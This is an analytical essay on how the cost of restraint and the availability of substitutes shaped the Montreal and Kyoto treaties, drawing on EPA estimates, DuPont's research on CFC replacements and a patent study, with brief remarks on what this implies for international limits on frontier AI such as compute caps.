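# The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes in ozone, climate and AI cooperation

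## What restraint costs a state and what a substitute changes

To reduce dangers that cross borders, states usually have to agree to stop or limit something they find useful. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. People usually cite Montreal as a success of environmental diplomacy and Kyoto as a disappointment. A common explanation is that the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap replacements, while coal, oil and gas did not. If that is right, it matters for any agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence, because states would want to know what they could use in place of the systems they gave up.

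*Restraint* here means that a state gives up or limits an activity it could carry on. A *substitute* is a permitted alternative that does the same job without the harm that prompted the limit.

### Ozone, climate and frontier AI

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants, partly because the alternatives of the time could catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers later used CFCs as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift up through the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from harmful sunlight. Less ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. By the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared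 the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

Greenhouse gases trap heat, and most of them come from burning coal, oil and gas. Nearly every state joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which required no cuts. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average over 2008 to 2012, but the United States refused to ratify it, and it set no limits for China or India. Far larger cuts will eventually be needed. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) explained in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that holding the concentration of carbon dioxide steady at any level eventually requires cutting net emissions to zero.

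Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them with very large amounts of computation, and a single model may write software, summarise intelligence reports and look for security holes in a computer network. The feared harms range from misuse by criminals or hostile states to systems that their own developers cannot control. A state could restrain itself by accepting a *compute cap*, a limit on the computation used to train a model. It could also choose *pacing*, running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use existing AI. States wanted CFCs mainly for cooling and spray cans, whereas they want frontier AI partly to be ahead of other states.

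### The claim under test

Barrett contrasted the treaties in a book chapter, *Montreal v. Kyoto* (1999). Sunstein found the chapter when his own article was nearly done and wrote that their conclusions greatly overlapped. In his reading, Barrett put more emphasis on enforcement and on *leakage*, the movement of a polluting activity from states that restrict it to states that do not.

The strongest version of the claim is that a state restrains itself when it judges that restraint will leave it better off. Industry could replace CFCs at modest cost, and the damage fell heavily on countries that used them, so the United States stood to gain from cutting even if no other country did. The Montreal Protocol extended to other countries cuts that its main backer would have made anyway. Fossil fuels had no replacement at a comparable price, and a state that cut emissions alone gained almost nothing.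 On this view, the quality of the diplomacy would not have changed Montreal's success or Kyoto's failure.

Neither author goes quite that far. Sunstein builds his case on the payoffs as American officials saw them. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal cuts to cost the country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other state took part, whereas influential analyses of Kyoto found that the United States would lose even if everyone complied. But the ozone figures don't fit the popular version of the claim well, because the cuts could have cost sixty times as much and the United States would still have come out ahead on its own. Most of the expected American gain came from the huge value of avoided disease. Cheap substitutes helped in a different way, by lowering the expected cost and so weakening resistance from industry and the public.

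The better evidence for a cost-based explanation is that Britain and the United States switched sides. Britain, home of the large CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted controls on CFCs and later pushed for controls on greenhouse gases. The United States did the reverse. A theory about what each country stood to lose can explain this, unlike a theory that some countries are simply greener than others. Sunstein adds that many states cut their CFCs before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. This is weaker evidence because, as he concedes in a footnote, states that expect a treaty may cut early.

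Barrett's judgement of how easy the ozone problem was seems to depend on what he is arguing. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he put ozone protection among the successes that "were relatively easy". Two years later he wrote that it looks easy only in hindsight. He granted that replacing the chemicals cost little and that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but argued that the treaty itself "made a huge difference". It paid developing countries for their compliance costs and banned trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out. In a report for a British think tank, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he called these incentives to join and comply the most important reason for Montreal's success. In this rival account, payments and threats produced much of the success that is popularly credited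 to cheap substitutes.

### Net cost, own benefit and relative loss

"Cheap" and "costly" hide several different quantities. The *net cost of restraint*, *c*, is

*c* = *V* − *S* + *K*

where *V* is the value of the restricted activity to the state, *S* is the value of its best permitted substitute, and *K* is the cost of switching, such as new factories and redesigned refrigerators. A perfect substitute makes *S* equal to *V* and leaves only the switching cost. A substitute that beats the original by more than the switching cost makes *c* negative, and the state would do well to switch even if there were no harm to prevent.

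A state's *own benefit*, *b*, is what it gains from its own restraint even if no other state joins. When all states restrain themselves, each receives a larger benefit, *B*. Leaving rivalry aside, restraint is worthwhile for a state acting alone if *b* is greater than the cost, *c*, and as part of a universal agreement if *B* is greater than *c*.

When *c* lies between *b* and *B*, the states face a *prisoner's dilemma*: each does best by leaving the effort to others, but all end up worse off than if they had all made it. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, an article from a 1999 conference at Duke University, lists both ozone and climate among the problems that share the essential features of this dilemma. Sunstein disagrees about ozone, because *b* exceeded *c* for the United States and some other key states. He also doubts that the dilemma describes Kyoto.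 On the prevailing American estimates, *c* exceeded even *B*, so the United States would have lost by complying even if that had guaranteed that everyone else complied.

The disagreement over ozone shrinks once *b* and *c* are specified by state and date. Sunstein accepts that developing countries saw too little benefit to act without payment. He also reports projections in which the United States benefits less over time from its own restraint. Without controls, the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050, compared with 10.4% if the United States alone acted and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, the loss would be 50% without controls and 49% with American action alone, since most of the chemicals would by then come from other countries. Acting alone was worthwhile for the United States for some decades, but it would not have solved the problem in the long run.

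The last quantity, the *relative loss* *R*, is how far a restrained state falls behind rivals that do not restrain themselves. It is a separate quantity because it depends on what other states do. If every rival accepts the same limit and keeps to it, *R* is zero, though each state still bears *c*. In the ozone case, the relative loss was commercial. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, Europe overtook it as the leading source of CFC emissions. DuPont, the largest American producer, later urged that an agreement include as many states as possible, so that production would not move to countries outside it.

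### An illustration with ten states

The following numbers are invented. Ten identical states each carry on a harmful activity. Restraint costs a state 6, and each state's restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. In the second row of the table, a substitute cuts the cost to 0.5. In the third, the substitute is still available, but the states are also rivals, so a lone holdout gains an advantage worth 3 over the others.

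| | One state restrains itself alone | All ten restrain themselves | One state holds out while nine restrain themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 6 | −5 | 4 each | 9 for the holdout |
| *c* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 each | 9 for the holdout |
| *c* = 0.5, with rivalry | 0.5 less *R* | 9.5 each | 12 for the holdout |

The top row is the prisoner's dilemma. A state that acts alone gives up 6 to get 1. If all ten restrain themselves, each is better off by 4, but a state that holds out while the other nine restrain themselves gets 9. Unilateral climate pledges have followed a similar pattern. Barrett recounts that after a 1988 conference in Toronto, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, and that none did.

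States try to escape the trap by making treaty obligations conditional. In the example, seven states that restrain themselves together each gain 1 overall, so a treaty that takes effect only with seven members never leaves them worse off than having no treaty. But the three states outside get 7 each without restraining themselves, so every state would prefer to be one of the three. Conditional offers have a poor record in climate diplomacy. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if the other rich industrial countries did too, but they refused and it dropped the plan.

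With a substitute that lowers the cost of restraint, *c*, to 0.5, a state gains by acting alone. Joining earns it 9.5 and holding out earns 9, so no enforcement is needed. A penalty can produce the same result without a substitute. With *c* at 6, joining is the better choice if a trade ban reduces an outsider's payoff by more than 5. We therefore can't tell from the Montreal Protocol alone whether cheap substitutes or credible threats produced cooperation, because it had both and either could have been enough.

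Rivalry brings back the temptation to hold out. The holdout gets 12 and a member gets 9.5, even though the substitute costs the same as before. Lowering the cost would remove the temptation on its own only if *c* fell below −2, meaning the substitute would have to be worth clearly more than what it replaces. Otherwise someone has to impose a penalty of more than 2.5 on the holdout or take away its competitive advantage.

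### What a substitute has to replace

The rivalry advantage comes from particular uses of a technology, and a substitute may serve some uses but not others. For example, the refrigerants used before CFCs kept food cold, but they were flammable or toxic, so going back to them would have meant giving up safety. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans. The American ban of 1978 covered nonessential uses, with exemptions available on application for essential ones, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95% at little cost. Safe replacements for the remaining uses took longer, and Sunstein dates industry's significant progress on them to about 1986. Halons, a related family of chemicals also covered by the Montreal Protocol, had military as well as commercial uses.

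A state considering a limit on frontier AI has to count military uses as well as civilian ones. If the models permitted under a compute cap handle programming, customer service and medical paperwork nearly as well as a forbidden one would, the net cost of the cap is small. But if only the forbidden model could also break into an adversary's networks, a rival that ignored the cap would gain the kind of advantage described in the third row. The state could then reasonably refuse the cap, even while agreeing that the permitted models are an excellent substitute for nearly everything its citizens do with AI. It might accept if the permitted models also served the military purpose, or if it were confident that its rivals were keeping to the same limit.

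### Size, bearer and timing

Each case requires an estimate of the cost of restraint, and the date of the estimate matters because governments base their decisions on the cost they expect, which can be far from the actual cost. The United States expected the Montreal Protocol cuts to cost little, and according to Sunstein they cost even less because of technological innovation.

Even when the total cost of an agreement is low, the cost to a party with a veto can be high. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries copy its ban on CFC spray cans, which would have cost the United States almost nothing and Britain a good deal. Within countries, the ozone treaty was unusually easy on the firms that had to change. The companies that made the old chemicals were also, as Barrett observed, the best placed to make the new ones, and the treaty opened a market for the replacements as it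 closed the old one. Coal companies seem unlikely to benefit from a climate treaty in the same way.

*Induced substitutes*, which firms develop because a limit exists or because they expect one, complicate the claim. Sunstein's account of the ozone history gives evidence both that substitutes led to limits and that limits led to substitutes. American producers began to support international controls in 1986, before the treaty, apparently because they had made progress on replacements. But earlier American rules had already given them a reason to look for replacements, and they were keener to develop them when they expected a world market. If substitutes came first, states that face an expensive limit have some reason to wait for technology. But if limits led firms to develop substitutes, a state that estimates the cost of restraint from the alternatives on sale today will overestimate it.

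## What controls on CFCs were expected to cost and who paid

The first and cheapest limit on CFCs came in 1978, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned them as propellants in nonessential spray cans. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use in 1974. Alternatives were already on sale. According to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), makers of pump sprays and of cans propelled by hydrocarbons advertised that their products contained no CFCs, and worried consumers switched to them. Sunstein reports that Americans quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Someone who changed deodorants lost very little, so *S* in the cost formula was close to *V*, and many manufacturers had already paid *K*.

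Even a cheap ban could look like a mistake once its expected benefit shrank. Around 1980, new laboratory data on the chemical reactions involved led scientists to lower their forecasts of ozone loss. Bailey, in *Risks, Costs, and Benefits of Fluorocarbon Regulation*, reviewed a 1980 economic study and suggested that regulation would do more harm than good, and that the best time to decide was about ten years away. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. The ban had not become more expensive in the meantime, and its expected benefit grew again a few years later.

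The same ban would have cost Britain more, because British producers still had the business that American producers had lost. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports. British shoppers would presumably have missed CFC spray cans no more than American shoppers did. The loss would have fallen mainly on Imperial Chemical Industries, a company the government listened to closely.

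By 1987 the ban had also made further cuts harder for the United States. Spray cans now accounted for only about 3% of American use, weighted by damage to ozone, so the next cuts had to come from refrigeration, foams and solvents. European countries could begin with spray cans. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) includes a proposal to count equal percentage cuts only after every country had given up nonessential aerosols, and a warning that countries without a ban would probably refuse. Britain's reluctance to sign a treaty that cut everyone by the same percentage is easier to explain by who would have borne the cost than by the cost of replacing CFCs, which alone should have made Britain keener than the United States.

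### EPA's estimate for the United States

Sunstein quotes EPA estimates that if the United States acted alone, controls on CFCs would cost $21 billion and bring benefits of $1,373 billion. The EPA analysis also covered the treaty and several weaker limits. It estimated that with the treaty in force, the cost would be the same and the benefits would rise to $3,575 billion. The table gives the amounts in billions of 1985 dollars.

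| Limit | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then a 20% cut | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then a 50% cut | 3,488 | 13 |
| 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons, as in the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same limits, adopted by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |

EPA's engineers estimated the costs by pricing the alternatives for each use of CFCs, including other chemicals, recycling, and doing without the product. DuPont expected the replacement chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, but the estimated total was small, partly because CFCs made up a very small part of the final product's price in most uses.

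The benefits depend on a forecast of what would happen without controls. EPA assumed that CFC use would grow until 2050 and then level off, and that the ozone layer would be at least 50% thinner by the end of the 21st century. Among Americans born before 2075, the thinning would cause about 178 million extra cases of the more common skin cancers, 890,000 extra melanomas and 3.7 million extra deaths. EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million. Avoided skin cancer accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Preventing most of the expected 20 million extra cataracts was worth only $1 billion to $3 billion, less than the expected gain to farmers from healthier crops.

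Sunstein attributes the figures to a longer forecast, which projected more than five million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cataracts by 2165, and estimated that a 50% cut would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cataracts. But EPA's dollar totals leave out anyone born after 2075, so in that respect they understate the benefit.

The choice of discount rate has the opposite effect. A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a future benefit for each year of delay, and EPA used a low rate of 2%. At that rate, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today. At 6%, it is worth about $3,000. Most of the avoided deaths lay far in the future, so the rate affected the results more than anything else EPA varied. When EPA raised it to 6%, the treaty's benefits fell from about 170 times its costs to about 12 times, counting only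 avoided cancer deaths as benefits.

Other parts of EPA's analysis were also uncertain or incomplete. EPA called the future growth of CFC and halon use the greatest single uncertainty about the risk. Its $21 billion cost estimate depended on industry adopting the alternatives quickly, and slow adoption would raise the cost to $40 billion. The estimate left out temporary layoffs and any unknown hazards of the replacement chemicals. When estimating the benefits of controls, EPA put no value on avoiding the pain of skin cancer or damage to the human immune system, and it left out most of the possible damage to ecosystems.

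Critics have mostly disputed the benefits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011), written by opponents of EPA's later ozone rules, argues that nobody has measured the long-term rise in ultraviolet radiation that the agency predicted, and that no clear evidence links ozone loss to rising rates of skin cancer. The institute campaigns against regulation, but the second point is fair, since EPA had to infer the link from laboratory work and comparisons between populations. The first point is weaker because EPA predicted the worst ozone loss for a world without controls. With controls, it predicted a loss of about 2% by 2050, so the absence of a large rise in ultraviolet radiation by 2011 is little evidence of what the treaty did or didn't prevent.

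EPA estimated that a freeze would have brought the United States 93% of the treaty's benefit for a third of the cost, because most of the forecast damage came from growth in CFC use. The European Community was proposing a freeze, which on these figures was a much better offer than its reputation suggests, provided that it covered all the main CFCs. At first the Europeans wanted to include only two. The full treaty was still worthwhile for the United States, since it added $261 billion in benefits over a freeze for an extra $14 billion in costs.

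### Why the United States waited for others

The benefits of acting alone would still exceed the costs under less favorable assumptions. The ratio of benefits to costs is about 65 to 1. If a 6% discount rate reduced that ratio in the same proportion as it reduced the treaty's ratio, it would fall to between 4 and 5 to 1, and slow adoption by industry would bring it down to a little over 2 to 1. This rough calculation probably understates the ratio. The gains from acting alone would come mostly in the earlier decades, before growth elsewhere overwhelmed them, so a higher discount rate should reduce them less.

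The United States still did not go ahead alone. When EPA proposed its rules in December 1987, its administrator, Lee Thomas, said in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that some other nations might decide they did not need to join if the agency imposed limits independently. Steve Shimberg, a spokesman quoted in the same article, said that EPA would put no controls into effect if ratification were delayed. EPA's own figures support Thomas's caution. Other countries' participation was worth $2,202 billion to the United States, the difference between $3,575 billion and $1,373 billion, and acting first might have put some of that at risk. A state can have good reason to delay its own controls even when *b* is far greater than *c*, if it can use them to bargain for other countries' participation.

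The Reagan administration had a further reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on further CFC rules by 1 December 1987. The Clean Air Act set a lower threshold for action than other environmental laws did. Officials therefore had to consider that American firms might face new limits even if their foreign competitors did not, and the cabinet papers list avoiding this disadvantage as an important aim of the negotiations. Compared with equally strict domestic rules, a treaty would cost the United States nothing extra and would also bind its competitors.

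### Whether the studies shaped the decision

Sunstein credits cost-benefit analysis with a large role in the American decision. In the spring of 1987, EPA wanted strong controls, the Office of Management and Budget was sceptical, and several cabinet agencies asked for a review of the negotiating position. Richard Benedick, the State Department official who briefed the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council on 20 May, later called a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break".

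Five days before that meeting, Moore (1987) set out the economists' figures in *Ozone Background Paper*. A freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued this benefit at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. He thought this cut also appeared justified, though with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs, and noted that it would go ahead only after another review of the science and the costs.

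Moore's estimate was a second opinion on the economics only, because it used the number of deaths from EPA's risk assessment. Fifteen months later, EPA valued a freeze and a 20% cut at $3,396 billion, about two and a half times Moore's figure. Officials could be confident that the benefits were much larger than the costs, but they had no reliable estimate of how much larger.

A sceptic could object that the studies only justified a decision the government had already taken, and the dates give this considerable support. The State Department had set the American objectives, including an early freeze and long-term cuts of perhaps 95%, on 28 November 1986, almost six months before Moore's memo. On the day of the cabinet meeting, the White House Council on Environmental Quality circulated a memo arguing it was "quite late for a reversal in our position". The Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for a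 prompt cut of at least 50%. EPA's table dates from August 1988, after the United States had signed and ratified the treaty. Even the draft analysis appeared three months after the signing, so the figures of 21, 1,373 and 3,575 can't have persuaded anyone to negotiate.

But the papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library also show that in May 1987 cabinet members still had to decide whether to work for the treaty text then under negotiation, a stricter one or a looser one. Some agencies wanted even the first 20% cut to depend on a new vote of the treaty's members in 1990, and they disagreed about whether to schedule the next 30% at all. Moore's figures were directly relevant to both questions. The economists most likely helped supporters of the American position to defend it when other officials tried to weaken it, rather than creating the position themselves.

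That makes the case for a cost-based explanation weaker than Sunstein's table suggests, but doesn't refute it. Officials may have had a fair idea in 1986 that the controls would be cheap and the harm serious, even if no one had calculated a ratio. Sunstein cites the view that a comparison without numbers would have been enough to support regulation.

### The bill for consumers and the world

Consumers paid through higher prices, and some of that money went to the companies that made CFCs. EPA implemented the treaty by giving firms quotas, and Federal Trade Commission staff observed in 1988 that domestic producers received all of the permits to make the chemicals. With less for sale, each producer could charge more. EPA estimated that this would transfer $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from consumers to producers by 2000, compared with roughly $1 billion to $3 billion for the real cost of replacing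 CFCs over the same period.

EPA left these transfers out of the $21 billion because the country as a whole doesn't lose the money, although someone buying a refrigerator does. The arrangement gave producers a reason to accept the limit, but also a reason to bring out substitutes slowly. In EPA's pessimistic case, a two-year delay would have earned them more than $10 billion extra. EPA considered adding a fee to remove that incentive.

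There is little evidence of what the controls actually cost. Sunstein gives only one sentence to his claim that innovation brought the cost below the forecast. EPA had thought this likely, because its model included only technologies its engineers knew about, and at least one promising refrigerant mixture turned up after they had built the model. In *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman (2010), a critic of the phase-out, puts the cost much higher, at $445 to $994 per American household. His text appears to date from the 1990s, when the country had about 100 million households, so the total would be about $45 billion to $99 billion.

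Lieberman was estimating the cost of ending CFC production completely by 1995, whereas EPA's $21 billion was for a 50% cut by 1998, so his figure doesn't show that EPA was wrong about the original treaty. Neither number is an audit of what firms and households spent. This hardly matters for the American decision, because even $99 billion is a small fraction of the benefit that EPA expected from acting alone. It matters more for the general claim that limits turn out to cost less than governments fear, which a single sentence about innovation only weakly supports.

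Sunstein bases a rough global estimate on a 1997 Canadian study. Between 1987 and 2060, the treaty would cost $235 billion. It would prevent $459 billion in damage to fisheries, farming and materials, along with skin cancer deaths valued at $333 billion and other illness valued at $339 billion. The benefits are nearly five times the cost, a much lower ratio than the American one. The global estimate has the treaty preventing 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060, while EPA expected it to prevent millions in the United States alone. EPA's longer horizon explains part of the difference, but the rest is a reason to treat the American figures with caution. An advantage of the global estimate is that its conclusion doesn't depend on the value placed on a life. Even without the health benefits, the treaty would prevent damage worth nearly twice its cost.

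### Countries that saw a worse bargain

Britain, France and Italy led the European governments that wanted to wait and learn more. Industry had warned them that controls could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and their voters cared less about ozone than Americans did. European officials also doubted the science, and some suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

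It's less clear that the treaty was a worse deal for these countries. Europeans also get skin cancer, and they had not yet made the cheap cut in spray cans. Sunstein acknowledges that their governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits. But the United States accounted for 27% of world CFC use, so its own cuts did a fair amount to protect Americans. A smaller user such as Britain or Italy would have gained less from cutting alone, and so had more reason to wait for a general agreement.

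Developing countries had better grounds for reluctance. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of the chemicals. Skin cancer, the largest item in the American calculation, also mattered less to developing countries. Darker skin gives some protection against the more common skin cancers, and the American cabinet papers predicted that these countries would give them little weight. Cataracts and damage to crops and fisheries threatened developing countries too, but those harms were far off and people needed refrigerators soon. The global estimate includes 129 million avoided cases of cataract.

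The treaty dealt with this partly by giving developing countries more time. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years and then had another ten years to halve it. But American officials calculated that the concessions under discussion in May 1987 could double the global ceiling on production if developing countries used them in full.

Rich countries also agreed to pay into what became the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of giving up the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different refrigerant, the fund can pay for the conversion, but not for a factory that the owner would have built anyway. Once someone else pays the cost of restraint, *c*, even a small benefit makes restraint worthwhile.

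Sunstein put the fund's initial size at $400 million in a 2007 article and at $240 million in a shorter version a year later. Even if the United States had paid the larger amount alone, it would have spent less than 0.02% of the $2,202 billion it expected to gain from other countries' participation. Some of that gain depended on other industrial countries, but American forecasters were worried mostly about growth in CFC use in the countries the fund was meant to bring in.

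## Whether CFC substitutes came before or after the treaty

In 2002 the New York Times attributed the ozone agreement's success "in large part" to "readily available" substitutes. Sunstein similarly holds that American producers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators in Montreal, recalled instead that the protocol pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. If Benedick is right, the treaty helped lower the cost of giving up CFCs.

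### DuPont's search for a replacement

Chemists knew roughly which compounds might replace CFCs. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine and does not deplete the ozone layer, though HFCs warm the climate. Patents on such compounds go back to the 1930s, and manufacturers already made HCFC-22 on a large scale. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, the most promising substitute was HFC-134a. It was similar enough to CFC-12 that equipment would need few changes, but no firm had commercial experience with it.

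DuPont and a few other producers started research on substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign of rules that would force customers to pay. Greenpeace's case study, *Du Pont*, gives largely the same explanation in a more hostile tone, saying that the company suspended the work once Ronald Reagan took office because it knew there would be no political pressure.

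DuPont changed its public position in 1986. The *DuPont position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues*, circulated that September, still found no immediate danger at current emission levels. But it accepted that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times those levels, and it supported an international limit.

The expected price of a substitute had hardly changed in the meantime. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1987 an EPA panel of experts from five countries estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. No refrigerator maker would pay that while CFCs were plentiful. But a limit would make CFCs scarce, and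 a 1983 study estimated that just holding production at its 1980 level would raise their price by 500% to 1,000%, to between six and eleven times the old price. At those prices, the substitutes would have been cheaper than CFCs even without any technical advance.

In March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed, DuPont called for a complete phase-out. By then it was selling substitutes for some uses, including foam food packaging and the cleaning of electronic circuits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). For refrigeration and car air conditioning, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that DuPont was relying heavily on HFC-134a and expected safety tests to take at least five years. DuPont warned that if the alternatives weren't ready in time, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in the breeze. That warning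 is hard to reconcile with the claim that DuPont already had the substitutes it needed.

Other candidates also had problems. A plastics trade paper, read out in court in 1994 and reproduced in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), reported that DuPont had ruled out some existing compounds as too toxic. HCFC-141b could blow foam but raised worries about fire. Nobody had a system for manufacturing HCFC-124.

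Producers saved time by sharing work that gave none of them an advantage. Eight of them agreed to pool toxicity tests on HCFC-141b, at a cost of $2 million to $3 million, and hoped to finish in five years rather than six or seven. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that they still competed over manufacturing processes. Carmakers helped by jointly promising to adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could buy it, before regulators had approved it. Andersen and colleagues say this promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty required it. These writers took part in many of the events and tend to be generous about voluntary partnerships, but their explanation is believable because a guaranteed customer gives a company a reason to build a plant.

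Development then went quickly. DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company introduced its first HFC refrigerant blends in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. DuPont's HFC-134a process went from a computer model to commercial use in less than three years, according to ACHR News' *DuPont scientist elected to national academy of engineers for refrigerant development* (2009).

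### Why DuPont wanted a limit and ICI resisted one

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its scale gave it a substantial advantage over rivals (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Yet CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986 and were not especially profitable. The replacements would need patents, years of testing and expensive plants, all of which favour a large company with many chemists. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, call the resulting alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, reports that shareholders and business people saw the strategy as a wise way to maximise long-term profit.

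For all this to be true, DuPont only had to believe that it would compete well in developing a substitute, and that a treaty would force its competitors to develop substitutes too. It did not need a finished one. The Europeans went further and suspected that the Americans already had secret substitutes. A few science sceptics went further still and claimed that producers had invented the ozone scare because their patents were running out. But General Motors patented CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, so those patents would have expired decades before the scare.

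Imperial Chemical Industries still had its spray-can business to protect, and Andersen and colleagues describe it as obstructive and slow to accept the science even after the treaty was signed. It later became one of the ten companies with the most patents on CFC substitutes, so it seems to have changed course after the treaty. The European Community also changed course, and finished phasing out CFCs about a year ahead of the treaty's schedule and before the United States. If American firms did have a secret lead, it wasn't large enough to keep Europe dependent on CFCs for long.

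### Dugoua's count of patents and articles

The economist Eugenie Dugoua conducted the only systematic test of the two accounts. It first appeared as a working paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021), and was published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

Dugoua listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-funded environmental study of December 1988 and the other two from histories of the period. She then searched American patents and a large database of scientific articles for every English name of each compound (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the compounds.

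A rise after 1987 could simply mean that chemists were publishing and patenting more of everything. So Dugoua needed chemicals with similar industrial uses and no connection to ozone, and chose them from a list of hazardous air pollutants that includes benzene and formaldehyde. She dropped three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes, along with any that inventors mentioned far more often than the substitutes. From the rest she picked the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest. The comparison, known as difference-in-differences, is

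effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

where *A* is the average yearly number of patents per substitute, *H* is the same for the control chemicals, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the treaty. She also adjusted for the subjects the documents covered, using software that sorts texts by the words they contain. She stopped counting patents after 1992 and articles after 1995, because new American rules on the control chemicals began to take shape in 1993.

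She also compared the 14 substitutes, as a single group, with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the group's history up to 1985.

| Comparison | Extra patents a year | Extra articles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average substitute against 28 controls | 21 (almost 400%) | 13 (576%) |
| The same, counting years with no mentions | 17 (about 300%) | 8 (about 350%) |
| All 14 substitutes against a synthetic control | 84 (135%) | 49 (177%) |

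The working paper's main figures are increases of 400% in patents and 500% in articles. The 2023 revision repeats them in its introduction, but its detailed results show a 576% increase in articles. The abstract of the journal article keeps the conclusion but gives no percentages.

The headline figures probably overstate how much research increased. The adjustment for subject matter leaves out every year in which nobody mentioned a given chemical. When Dugoua includes those years, without the adjustment, the gains are smaller. The middle row shows these gains as percentages of the same pre-treaty averages. The comparison by chemical also counts 1,234 of the patents more than once because they name more than one substitute. The synthetic control counts every document once, so its 135% increase is the better guide to the growth in patenting, and it still means that patenting on substitutes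 more than doubled.

The list itself is a harder problem, because most of it dates from fifteen months after the signing, when companies had already decided which compounds to pursue. A candidate that chemists studied in 1979 and then abandoned wouldn't appear, so the list may understate the amount of earlier research. The known chemistry limits how much the list could have missed, because the plausible candidates all belonged to two small families.

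Dugoua also tested the European suspicion that DuPont had been hiding a working substitute. Once the treaty made such a substitute valuable, DuPont would have hurried to patent it before a rival did, and patents would have jumped within months. Instead, monthly patent counts climbed gradually, and the trend looks similar for newcomers and for firms with earlier patents on substitutes. Newcomers made up 87% of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987 and took out 43% of the patents.

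In the weeks after the treaty was signed, DuPont and its rival Allied both applied for patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that the companies had a head start on some technologies, which seems right. The Europeans were partly right, but most of the two companies' patents came after 1989, and a firm with a complete solution would have had less left to invent.

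### Substitutes in use and limits in prospect

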